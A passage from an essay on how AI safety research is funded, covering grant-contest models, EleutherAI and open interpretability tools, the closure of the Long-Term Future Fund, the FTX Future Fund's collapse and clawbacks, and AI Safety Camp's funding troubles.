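The researcher with that project will give up other research worth up to v* to win. The other winners have to match that proposal, but they can do so while giving up less research because their ideas are better. After subtracting the benefit of writing the proposal, a winner with a project worth v loses v*²/v.

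If the funder pays for 45 per cent of projects, v* is about 0.50. A researcher whose project is worth 0.80 loses 0.31 to proposal writing and comes out 0.49 ahead. If the funder pays for 15 per cent, v* rises to 0.71. The same researcher still wins, but now loses 0.63 and is only 0.17 ahead. Averaging over all the winners gives these figures:

| Per funded project | 45% funded | 15% funded |
|---|---|---|
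| Average value | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Research lost to writing proposals | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Net gain to science | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Net gain if winning also brings prestige worth 0.25 to the researcher | 0.09 | −0.04 |

A more selective funder gets better projects, but applicants lose so much research time applying that science gains less from each award. Prestige makes this worse because people work harder to win it without having better ideas. In extreme cases, the programme does more harm than good.

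Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers to illustrate the model, not to fit data. The losses are smaller when reviewers are imperfect, because top applicants have little reason to polish a proposal if the panel can't tell the difference. But Gross and Bergstrom prove that the gain per award must eventually fall as awards become scarce, provided reviewers don't systematically prefer weaker proposals.

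One remedy is a partial lottery. Suppose 45 of every 100 proposals qualify and the funder draws 15 of them at random. Applicants put in less work because the bar is lower and qualifying brings only a chance of funding. The yield per award then rises from 0.18 to 0.28, and the total for the 15 awards rises from 2.7 to 4.2. In 2019, Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study that compared the two systems in practice. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) now provides some evidence, having found lower estimated costs in a German funding line that drew lots before review.

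The model partly supports both sides of the 2021 argument. With 100 potential applicants, increasing the number of awards from 15 to 45 cuts the research lost per award by about 40 per cent, as the commenter would expect. But total losses nearly double, from 9 to 17, which is closer to Wentworth's view that a large influx of money draws more effort into persuasion.

But the model leaves out most of what worried them. It takes the projects as given, so it doesn't include researchers abandoning good ideas for fashionable ones. It also assumes that proposals for better projects are easier to write, and that judges don't systematically rank worse projects above better ones. Wentworth doubts that funders in alignment can recognise good work. If he is right, a partial lottery would still save applicants' time, but the screening before the lottery would do little to raise the quality of the proposals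 that enter it.

### When funders wait longer

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared how two ways of funding American biologists affect what they choose to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints a scientist for five years, lets them change direction and is fairly forgiving at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds a specified project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project has failed will struggle to renew the grant.

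HHMI picks outstanding people, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. The economists instead compared changes over time in the output of 73 HHMI investigators and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group. An HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number in the top 1 per cent by citations by 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

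This supports Shimi's view that a longer horizon changes what people attempt. It can't show how much of the effect came from the longer horizon, because HHMI also gives its scientists more money. HHMI chooses established scientists with laboratories and years of published work, while the Long-Term Future Fund was often paying for someone's first project. Giving five years of freedom to an applicant with no record would be much riskier.

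The study is more relevant to people like Turner, whom the fund had watched for three years before it offered him a full year's pay. Even the NIH grants, the study's short-term option, last several times longer than the six months or a year the fund usually paid for. A safety funder could move its best grantees to three-year grants and still offer shorter grants than the NIH. The results would be harder to judge, though, because citations are a poorer guide to progress in a field whose researchers disagree about what the problem is.

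### What an application costs

A proposal to a philanthropic funder in AI safety can be as short as two pages, and the applicant can get an answer in a few months. Astralis Foundation expected applicants who already had a project in mind to complete the first form for its autumn 2026 call in less than an hour, and it aimed to make final decisions within eight weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* lists four required questions about the current work, the use of the money, the people involved and the practical details.

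Government grants take far longer to apply for. Australian researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal. For American astronomers and psychologists seeking federal grants, the lead researcher spent 116 hours and the co-investigators another 55, together about a month of full-time work. The European Union's Horizon programme usually requires partners in several countries. Finding them and filling in the forms can take months, and a decision may take a year.

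A longer government proposal can still be worth the effort. Suppose an application to the Long-Term Future Fund took two days, for an average grant of about $38,000. A government proposal that takes 34 days is 17 times as much work, so with the same chance of success it would need to bring in about $646,000 to yield as much money per day. Many grants to university teams are that large. But independent researchers generally can't apply, because governments require the applicant to be a university or a research non-profit. Established groups also have a reason to apply before governments have settled what they want, because the first proposals will shape officials' idea of what good safety research looks like.

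A short application form does not necessarily make applying less work. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its main application, and researchers spent more time on it. Gross and Bergstrom regard this as support for their model, in which applicants' effort depends on how much a grant is worth and how many there are, regardless of the form's design. In AI safety, some of the effort probably goes into things outside the form, such as building a visible body of research and a good reputation among people the fund managers might consult. For Shimi, writing the two-page proposal was a small burden compared with the teaching he gave up so that he would have enough research to put in it.

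### The fund closes

In August 2026 the managers stepped down together and closed the fund. Caleb Parikh, who had led it, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others were making grants of this kind in 2017, but by 2026 several were, and he and his colleagues had other work they thought would do more good. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons. Parikh also found that the grants he liked best, which went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, tended to cause legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which by then housed the fund. Over time he noticed himself passing over applications that the centre would find difficult.

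He also thought that the ability to notice important ideas others had missed was scarcer than hours of evaluation, which were commonly seen as the field's main need, and that people who make grants all day lose touch with the research. This was why the fund had relied on part-timers. One of the fund's former managers replied to Bergal in 2023 that it should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. This person had decided not to return, partly because they were uneasy about busy people with little supervision moving money mostly within their own social circles.

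The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has hired a full-time team, as the critics wanted. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, it rarely expects to give more than $300,000 in one grant. Its staff have promised quarterly reports and want applicants to judge them on response times once those reports appear. A full-time team should at least be able to reply to applicants. It is harder to predict whether the team will also find another researcher like Turner, since Habryka backed him after years of reading research in the same field.

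The old fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed. Its managers decided to keep control of three-quarters of that money, for existing applicants and for projects in the first round of Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to the new fund. One commenter approved but pointed out that, because the field is so small, much of the money would inevitably go to the managers' friends and former colleagues.

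Parikh chose not to pass on the fund's name along with its money, because he thought its record belonged to the people who had made the decisions. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* takes much the same view. The donor-advising charity had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund since 2023 but would not extend that trust to its successor. It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, when there should be some grants to look at. The old fund's money lets the new managers make their first grants before then. Without it, they would have had to persuade donors before they had funded anything, much like the unknown founders in Steiner's essay.

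## Tools built before any grant: EleutherAI and open interpretability software

In July 2020, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced earlier that year but had not released. The group, which soon took the name EleutherAI, had no grant or staff and was not a legal entity. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from outside machine learning, and that anyone could take part.

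The founders gave safety as a main reason for the project. They thought that outsiders could not study the dangers of large language models while companies kept the models private, and that companies had an incentive to play down the dangers.

### Volunteers and borrowed chips

Leahy still had free access to TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2. EleutherAI (2021) recalls in a retrospective on its first year that nobody expected to get very far, but they had nothing better to do during the pandemic.

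OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers spent months assembling their own. They released the result, about 800 gigabytes of varied text called the Pile, on New Year's Day 2021. The next day they announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which promised enough graphics processors to train a model on GPT-3's scale. Neither side paid the other. In return for the processors, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, try to make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. EleutherAI already planned to do the last two.

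EleutherAI's first models, GPT-Neo, came out in March 2021 with up to 2.7 billion weights. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022 with 20 billion, then the largest openly available language model in English. The work went slowly because processors were scarce and most of the volunteers had day jobs. While training GPT-NeoX-20B, they had to clear space for saved copies of the model by hand, and the run crashed when they forgot, which happened more than once.

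They also wrote the Evaluation Harness, software that runs standard tests on language models the same way each time. This consistency matters because small differences in method can change scores a great deal. On one multiple-choice test, the usual method compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D. When EleutherAI compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, scores rose about as much as they would from making the model 26 times larger.

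### The volunteers leave

After GPT-NeoX-20B, the group went so quiet that its members sometimes wondered whether it was over. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, an alignment company, and others had gone to OpenAI or to Stability AI, which makes image generators. People wanted to be where the work was happening, so each departure encouraged the next. Phang and colleagues also list more ordinary problems of a volunteer project, such as people losing interest or delivering their part late or never.

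Leahy had found that volunteers would not do boring work without pay. Stella Biderman, who took over, similarly thought that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. She had offers from AI companies but spent the summer of 2022 planning a non-profit research institute. She restarted projects on the server and helped past and current contributors find money to work on them part-time, with substantial support from Stability AI. In December the group released Pythia, a family of models of different sizes for studying how a model changes as it learns.

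EleutherAI became a non-profit in early 2023. Its announcement said that doing research on top of a forty-hour job was unsustainable for most contributors, and that more than twenty of them were now working full-time. The Decoder named the funders as Stability AI, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and the design company Canva. One of the institute's leaders told The NonProfit Times that incorporating had allowed it to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. Safety philanthropy came later, when Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years for research led by Nora Belrose on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer.

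Biderman also turned down a well-known venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status, according to Herschander's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. The offer was over 30 times EleutherAI's annual budget, so the budget must have been less than about $3.3 million. Meanwhile, foundations were asking her how they could be sure she wouldn't "pull an OpenAI".

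By December 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and its models had more than 100 million downloads. It still works mainly on Discord and still starts projects before it has money for them. In August 2025 it ran a summer research programme at short notice with no budget, and it has since organised a second.

### Two smaller tools

Interpretability researchers study how a language model works by reading its internal activity at chosen points, altering it and seeing how the output changes. TransformerLens, a free software library created by Neel Nanda, lets them do this without writing the underlying code themselves. It may not have been built without a grant, because Open Philanthropy gave Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research. A researcher with such a grant can spend some of their time on software without asking a funder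 to evaluate the software first.

By 2025 Bryce Meyer was maintaining the library, which Nanda had handed on long before. Its main problem was that someone had to rebuild each new type of model inside it by hand, so it lagged behind the models people wanted to study. Meyer had a rough working version that wrapped the original model instead. He asked for $10,000 to spend two months finishing it, plus $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, provided the money through Manifund and declared that his own projects would benefit. More than 500 public code repositories relied on the library at the time, including some from Meta and from safety groups such as Redwood Research and METR.

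Other funding then covered full-time work for the rest of the year. When Meyer needed to step back, his former colleague Jonah Larson took over. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a version that handles 9,000 models, up from about 200. Free software can have many users and still no income, because they don't have to pay for it. Hundreds of projects depended on this library, yet its creator had needed to come back and find two months' pay for its maintainer.

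Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. It began as an online game. A language model contains many thousands of small units called neurons, and players guessed what each one responds to, such as a particular word or subject. Lin had the game working before he asked for money. Austin Chen of Manifund then gave him $2,500 as a retroactive grant, which pays for work already done, and another funder approved $25,000.

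That money ran out in February 2024, and Lin began paying the bills himself while working more than 70 hours a week. In his Manifund appeal, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he put the cost of another year at $250,000, including $90,000 in taxes as well as servers, contractors and his living costs. By then he had dropped the game and was working with Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, to turn the site into a reference where researchers could look up patterns they had found inside models. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for this version.

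Lin released Neuronpedia's code for anyone to copy and run (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025). The site now hosts interpretability releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba, and from universities and individuals. Anthropic is also among its supporters. The site was still adding material in November 2026.

### What a funder can learn from a working tool

Chen publicly explained why he backed Lin. He knew how to judge web applications, and this one was polished. He liked that Lin had gone ahead and built it, and Lin had a record of releasing apps that people used. Chen had only a weak sense of whether the game would help technical safety research, and he invited grantmakers who knew the subject to comment.

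The game did not last, but Chen now regards the grant as one of his most prescient. He had learned a lot about Lin from the demonstration, but little about whether the idea was good. This partly answers Wentworth's worry that funders cannot recognise good alignment work. A funder who can't judge the research may still be able to recognise a good engineer, who can build something else when researchers explain what they need.

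Releasing a tool also shows whether anyone wants it, which its makers may be bad at predicting. EleutherAI left the GPT-Neo models unreleased for months because it considered them practice for something bigger. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times within a few months of release. EleutherAI made the opposite mistake with GPT-NeoX-20B. It offered partly trained versions to anyone who asked, expecting researchers to want to see how the model had developed, but had received no serious requests by the end of 2022. Pythia served a similar purpose but was a family of models designed for comparison, and two papers had cited it within a week. A grant proposal written in 2020 would have contained EleutherAI's guesses about demand, and a reviewer would have had no way to correct them.

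EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and other groups had released one that large by the end of 2022. A funder who had paid EleutherAI to replicate GPT-3 might have recorded the project as a failure, even though the Pile, the smaller models and the harness turned out to be very useful.

Other people can use a tool even if its maker never gets a grant, whereas a rejected proposal usually helps nobody. Callum McDougall, who created ARENA, a training course for people entering technical safety work, credits TransformerLens with making the course possible. Users also become contributors. Phang and colleagues report anecdotally that people with hardly any computer science background were leading EleutherAI projects within weeks. These newcomers built a public record of their work without first persuading an employer or a grantmaker, which is one way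 out of the reputation loop that Steiner described.

The record helped when EleutherAI sought money for interpretability. Biderman recalled that she and Belrose spent about half an hour taking Open Philanthropy through their research, including recent papers, and another half hour on what they wanted to do next. She found the process very easy. Her experience differed sharply from that of Long-Term Future Fund applicants who waited months for an answer, but she and Belrose already had years of published work to discuss.

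### Who paid before the funders did

EleutherAI had no grant in its first two years, but it did have a great deal of donated equipment. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion weights and read about 400 billion tokens, so the final run needed about

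6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10²² operations.

If each processor performed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run took about 133,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, CoreWeave's contribution was worth around $270,000, not counting tests or crashes. That is about as much as seven average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Companies had commercial reasons to donate computing. CoreWeave wanted to end Microsoft's control over this kind of model, and it was soon selling access to GPT-NeoX-20B through a joint venture. A cloud company can expect customers for a language model that anyone may run, but it has much less to gain from a proof about how agents should reason or a course for beginners. Donated computing therefore tends to go to safety work that resembles a commercial product.

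The volunteers' employers in effect helped fund the research too, since their wages covered the volunteers' living costs while they did research at night. Lin relied on savings. Chen thought three or four weeks of engineering of that quality would cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. The $2,500 Lin received covered at most a quarter of that, and he had done the work without knowing whether he would get anything. A successful app developer can take that risk much more easily than a new graduate with rent to pay or someone whose employer owns whatever they write in the evenings.

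An unpaid builder who works in public also risks losing credit for their ideas. Phang and colleagues complained that outsiders had published ideas from EleutherAI's open discussions without attribution, and they feared that richer laboratories would carry out those ideas faster. They decided to accept this because they had gained so much from working openly. Losing credit is a greater concern for someone who hopes to use a first project to win a first grant.

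### The projects nobody hears about

People tell the stories of EleutherAI and Neuronpedia because both succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of the volunteers who worked on a tool for months, found no users and went back to their jobs. Suppose 20 people each give up three months' pay, worth $20,000, and two of them produce something useful. Each useful tool appears to have cost $20,000 in unpaid work, but the cost is $200,000 per tool once the failed attempts are counted. That may still be a good price, but the volunteers bear it, and 18 of the 20 have little to show for it.

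EleutherAI's history suggests how easily a useful project can disappear. In early 2022, three people there developed the Tuned Lens, a method for seeing what a language model would predict at each stage of its internal processing. One of them started a company, the others were busy, and the work sat unfinished until Belrose picked it up. It became part of the research that she and Biderman later discussed with Open Philanthropy. Without Belrose, it would probably have stayed unfinished and never been counted as a failure.

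Building first is also easier in some subjects than in others. A programmer can have a demonstration running in a month, while a theorist studying what it would mean for a machine to have a goal may have only notes after the first year of a two-year project. Theorists can publish drafts and don't need many processors, but grantmakers can't try out a draft the way they can try out a website, as the Long-Term Future Fund found with Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics. If funders come to expect a working demonstration, theorists will have a reason to write software they don't need or to choose questions that software can answer.

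Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to the way AI models develop during training, received funding before it had built anything. Four people with regranting budgets provided $143,000 in August 2023 so that it could start. It later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's appeal for its regranting programme. Such appeals naturally feature successes, so this account has the same bias as the stories about volunteers, but it does show that a group can become very large without having built anything first.

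### A team that had to ask

In 2025 Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau were raising money for Coordinal Research, which aimed to speed up safety research with AI systems. They had met on a programme for founders of safety organisations. One of their tools helps a researcher turn an idea into a detailed plan and some starting code. The other takes a plan, reads the background literature, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a report. They had a demonstration of the second tool online and had collected more than 400 open questions to try it on.

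The team had built first, on their savings, but could not get much further without money. Each attempt at a research question cost about $100 in computing, even without renting graphics processors, so trying all 400 questions once would have cost about $40,000. Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, hoped that three months of funded work would produce examples good enough to attract larger funders. They raised the first $10,000 through Manifund's site. The Long-Term Future Fund turned them down because they had applied as a for-profit company. They had told the fund two weeks before the decision that they were becoming a non-profit, but this was too late for that round. Another source then gave them enough money for six months.

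EleutherAI's volunteers faced a similar shortage of computing in 2020, but Leahy already had TPUs and CoreWeave soon offered more computing. Coordinal had a working prototype and two experienced founders but still needed a grant. For tools that are expensive to run, a fairly small amount of funding may be enough, but it may be needed early, between the first demonstration and the first convincing results.

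### Tools that help everyone

People with no interest in safety can also use an open model. Companies can build products on it, and other developers can learn from it how to train their own. Safety researchers can use the harness to measure what a model can do, but developers can also use it to check whether their latest version is better than the last. If faster progress in AI leaves less time to make it safe, EleutherAI's releases may have done harm, especially in the years when its models were the largest openly available.

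A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund later described turning down a request from Leahy on EleutherAI's behalf because most of its work looked like capabilities research. The fund would have been interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research. A record of working software can therefore count against an applicant if it demonstrates skill at work the funder would prefer nobody did.

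EleutherAI's main reply is that keeping models closed does little to make them safe. Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, told a US Senate forum that the safety filters on commercial models are easy to get around and do more for appearances than for safety. With an open model and its training data, outsiders can check whether the model is repeating text from that data or where its biases come from. She also accused companies of suspending the accounts of researchers who probed the limits of their products. Belrose has said that too many people in alignment think openness harms the world by speeding up AI or helping the wrong people, and that she strongly disagrees.

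These are good arguments that openness helps safety research, but they are a weaker answer to the worry about speed. In the same statement, Biderman called open-source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI and credited them with making training more efficient, which is roughly what critics fear. The disagreement is therefore about which effect is larger, and download counts can't settle it because they don't show what people did with the models.

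The balance has probably shifted in EleutherAI's favour. By the end of 2022, its largest model was only joint sixth in size among public models. The group took this as permission to stop racing for size and study interpretability and alignment, which it says it had always wanted to do. Another open model of modest size would now give developers little that they lack, but models like Pythia are still useful to people who study how models learn. EleutherAI has also begun to address the risk itself by developing safeguards that remain in an open model after someone retrains it. Interpretability tools raise a milder form of the problem. Lin expected people to use Neuronpedia's code for start-ups as well as for safety.

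Phang and colleagues concede that a group that holds its discussions in public cannot review each idea before it spreads. They weigh their major releases carefully and otherwise rely on members to be responsible. Leahy wanted more control, and part of what he sought in Conjecture was the power to stop employees from sharing dangerous information.

At Coordinal, Mehta and Thibodeau also planned to publish their research results but keep the core software private, opening it only to alignment researchers they had vetted. This is a sensible precaution, since a system meant to automate research could presumably automate capabilities research as well. But it gives up much of what helped EleutherAI, because strangers cannot download the software, improve it or show a funder that they depend on it.

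## The FTX Future Fund and the shortage after its collapse

Lin and Coordinal's founders lived on savings because money for a first project was hard to find, but for about eight months in 2022 it was unusually easy to find. On 28 February, the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened the Future Fund, mostly with money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said they planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could give up to $1 billion. Their causes included AI safety, preventing pandemics and improving institutions.

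### How the fund gave money away

Four people ran the fund at first, and none of them specialised in a single cause. They wanted to find ways to give away very large sums without using much of their time. One such way was an open call, which gave applicants three weeks to propose a project of any size.

The other was regranting, in which the fund gave outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on grants of their choice within about six months. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, wanted regrantors to find projects the fund would miss, so they discouraged grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported. Regrantors could give money to people they knew if they declared any conflict of interest. The fund checked each recommendation mainly for conflicts and possible harm, and usually approved it within 72 hours.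 By the summer the fund had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them.

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported the results of the Future Fund's first four months in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Who chose the grants | Grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
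| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff, from their own search | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

AI received about 15 per cent of the money, and regrantors chose most of the AI grants. At that pace, the fund would have spent around $60 million a year on AI. A commenter on Wentworth's 2023 post put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2022 at just over $70 million, so the field had almost gained a second funder of similar size.

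Two of the staff's own grants, $15 million to Longview and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, together exceeded all the AI grants combined. Fortune (2022) later pointed out that Longview's website listed two of the fund's leaders, Nick Beckstead and the philosopher William MacAskill, as advisers.

### What fast money rewarded

The AI grants ranged from a few thousand dollars to several million. Ought, a non-profit, received $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with his students and collaborators. A nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety received up to $490,000 for as many as 100 students. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of research or study, mostly on AI safety.

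The fund's speed sometimes affected what a person did next. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and the student accepted it before a competing offer from a law firm expired. He would probably have taken the law firm's offer if the fund had needed two months to decide.

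But fast decisions mostly helped people who were already close to the field. The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4 per cent of them. Beckstead and his colleagues had hoped that technology founders with some sympathy for their aims would apply, but few did. Most of the promising proposals came from people already working on these subjects or from effective altruists. A commenter objected that three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a plan. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. The result is therefore weak evidence that outside founders don't exist, but it suggests that a large offer of money won't attract them within three weeks.

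The offer also changed what people asked for. The fund had advertised for projects that might eventually spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some applicants asked for that much straight away, although the fund wanted them to start small and grow once they had shown some success. Even with $100 million to give away, staff complained that many plans were vague, and they found first drafts and prototypes much more interesting than descriptions of what someone hoped to do.

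The fund was happier with regranting, which took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call and mostly found projects the staff hadn't known about. By June, though, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and judged quality partly by whether it later supported the same projects itself. This gave regrantors a reason to pick projects the fund would like, which may not have been the ones that did the most good.

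The fund also kept the regrantors' names secret. Commenters who defended this expected that if the names were public, applicants would study a regrantor's blog and tailor their proposals to it. One knew a former grantmaker who had quit partly because of the flattery. Secrecy made tailoring and flattery harder, but once the open call had closed, people who didn't know a regrantor had no obvious way to apply.

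Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that people called this period the Summer of Love. Everyone got their projects funded, and many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, but very few of them found jobs. Kidd thought it came roughly two years too soon. The money had attracted newcomers faster than organisations could hire them, much as Steiner would have expected.

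### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

On 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing, the fund's team resigned together. In an open letter reported by Fortune (2022), they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

People who had already received their money could lose it too. A bankrupt company's estate can sometimes demand back money the company gave away before it failed, known as a clawback, to repay creditors. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 donations and pursued the largest first. Molly, writing for Open Philanthropy's legal team in 2024, said a court-appointed examiner had found that the lawyers recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing. The lawyers had decided that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were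 worth, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

In October 2023 the estate asked a court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. The estate alleged that the centre had not responded to requests to account for the money voluntarily, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. The American arm of Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to settle. A commenter in a thread started by Habryka thought the charity had most likely concluded that it had no viable defence for money received in 2022.

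The estate's two-year deadline for suing in the American bankruptcy court passed in November 2024. Until then, a cautious charity had good reason to leave its grant unspent, and could lose two years' use of it even if it never had to return the money.

Other funders offered help within days. The EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* lists an emergency fund from Nonlinear, a small charity, on 13 November. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, posted three days later, invited applications from people in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism who had never received their FTX grants or wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. The form was short, and one applicant reported that it required the old FTX proposal but no new writing. Open Philanthropy promised nobody a grant, however, and did not plan to insure grantees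 against clawbacks. One commenter thought such insurance might backfire, because people are more willing to sue someone whose insurer can pay.

### A smaller budget and a higher bar

Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value during 2022, mainly because share prices fell. It paused most new commitments in the areas FTX had supported while it worked out what it could still afford.

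Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, describes how Open Philanthropy chose a new standard. Staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, together with some that FTX-linked funders had made. They then looked at how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. If capital C earns a yearly return r after inflation and has to last n years, the yearly budget is

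B = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A funder earning 5 per cent a year can spend about 8 per cent of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or 5.5 per cent for 50 years. If its capital falls from $1 billion to $500 million, its 20-year budget drops from about $80 million a year to $40 million, however good the applicants are.

Karnofsky estimated that only 40 to 70 per cent of Open Philanthropy's recent spending in these areas would have met the new standard. He did not think the rest had been bad. The standard was higher because there were more good projects to choose from and less money from other donors. He still expected spending in these areas to hold steady or rise.

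### Two shortages at once

Wentworth still distrusted large sums when he reported a shortage of money in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, nearly two years after his exchange with Steiner. In the comments, he said he would rather have no funding than government funding, because of the incentives attached to it. But he changed his advice to applicants. Grantmakers had previously told him that most people asked for too little, and he now suggested that applicants might do better by asking for less.

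One commenter described the shortage as a delayed effect of FTX. FTX's grants, and the expectation of more, had started projects and drawn people into the field. After the collapse, those people applied to the remaining funders at the same time as the usual newcomers. This seems a better explanation than the lost money alone, because Open Philanthropy wasn't planning to cut its total spending in these areas.

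Others in the discussion had heard that Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person there working primarily on grants for technical safety research. She had begun in November 2022, the month FTX failed, and spent her first few months assessing applicants affected by the collapse, mostly academics. Renewals and referrals then took much of her time. She held off on an open call for applications because she could not have kept up with them. She was also wary of new organisations with inexperienced founders, which took more time to assess and often ran into complications.

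The Long-Term Future Fund had nearly run out of money that summer, so an extra $1 million would have paid for more research almost at once. Open Philanthropy might have had to hold the same amount until Cotra had time to spend it.

A shortage of grantmakers also favours large grants. By one commenter's count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022 with a median of $239,000, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 with a median of $19,000. A $10,000 request from a stranger can take as long to assess as a $1 million request from a well-known organisation, so a busy grantmaker can distribute far more money by funding the organisation. The commenter thought Redwood Research might find it easier to get $1 million than an individual would to get $10,000.

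FTX's collapse made both shortages worse, because the field lost the fund's money and more than 100 people with the power to direct it. Regrantors had already looked into dozens of AI projects, but Open Philanthropy used its own standards to reassess those left without funding, which took up the time of its few grantmakers.

### A training camp that might close

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers in small online teams that each work part-time on a research project. Some of its earlier grants came from FTX money, and after the collapse it set aside $255,000 in case the estate claimed it. In June 2023 the camp froze the salaries of its three staff. One had to leave, and the other two ran the ninth camp as volunteers.

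That camp had 130 participants and 26 projects when Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, announced that they could not afford to run another without funding. They needed $28,000 for a minimal version. Arb Research, which the camp had hired to assess its work, preliminarily estimated that each new safety researcher cost between $12,000 and $30,000. At that price, the frozen $255,000 would have produced between 8 and 21 researchers. The true number might be lower, since some participants would have entered the field anyway.

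The camp struggled because of doubts about its quality as well as a lack of money. Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher, thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that funders had turned it down for good reason. He expected the best applicants to choose MATS, found few recent papers from the camp and doubted one organiser's ability to tell good research from bad. Habryka had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant. Almost none of the project leads excited him, and he thought they were much weaker than those in earlier years.

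Linsefors replied that the camp existed for people whom MATS would miss, and that some of its participants later got into MATS. A researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, had donated €5,000. He thought he might never have entered the field without the camp he attended in 2022, and believed that four of the six people on his team had attended one of the camps. He didn't consider a rejection by funders strong evidence against a project. His experience is good evidence for the earlier camps but a weaker response to Habryka, who objected to a later one. The 2022 camp had many established mentors, while the later camps relied on less experienced project leaders.

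The camp survived on a small budget. In December 2024, Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch asked for between $15,000 and $300,000 in *Funding Case* (2024). The lower amount would be enough to help ten projects without a full programme, and the higher would cover stipends for 40. Remmelt made another appeal a month later in *We don't want to post again* (2025).

### One donor or several

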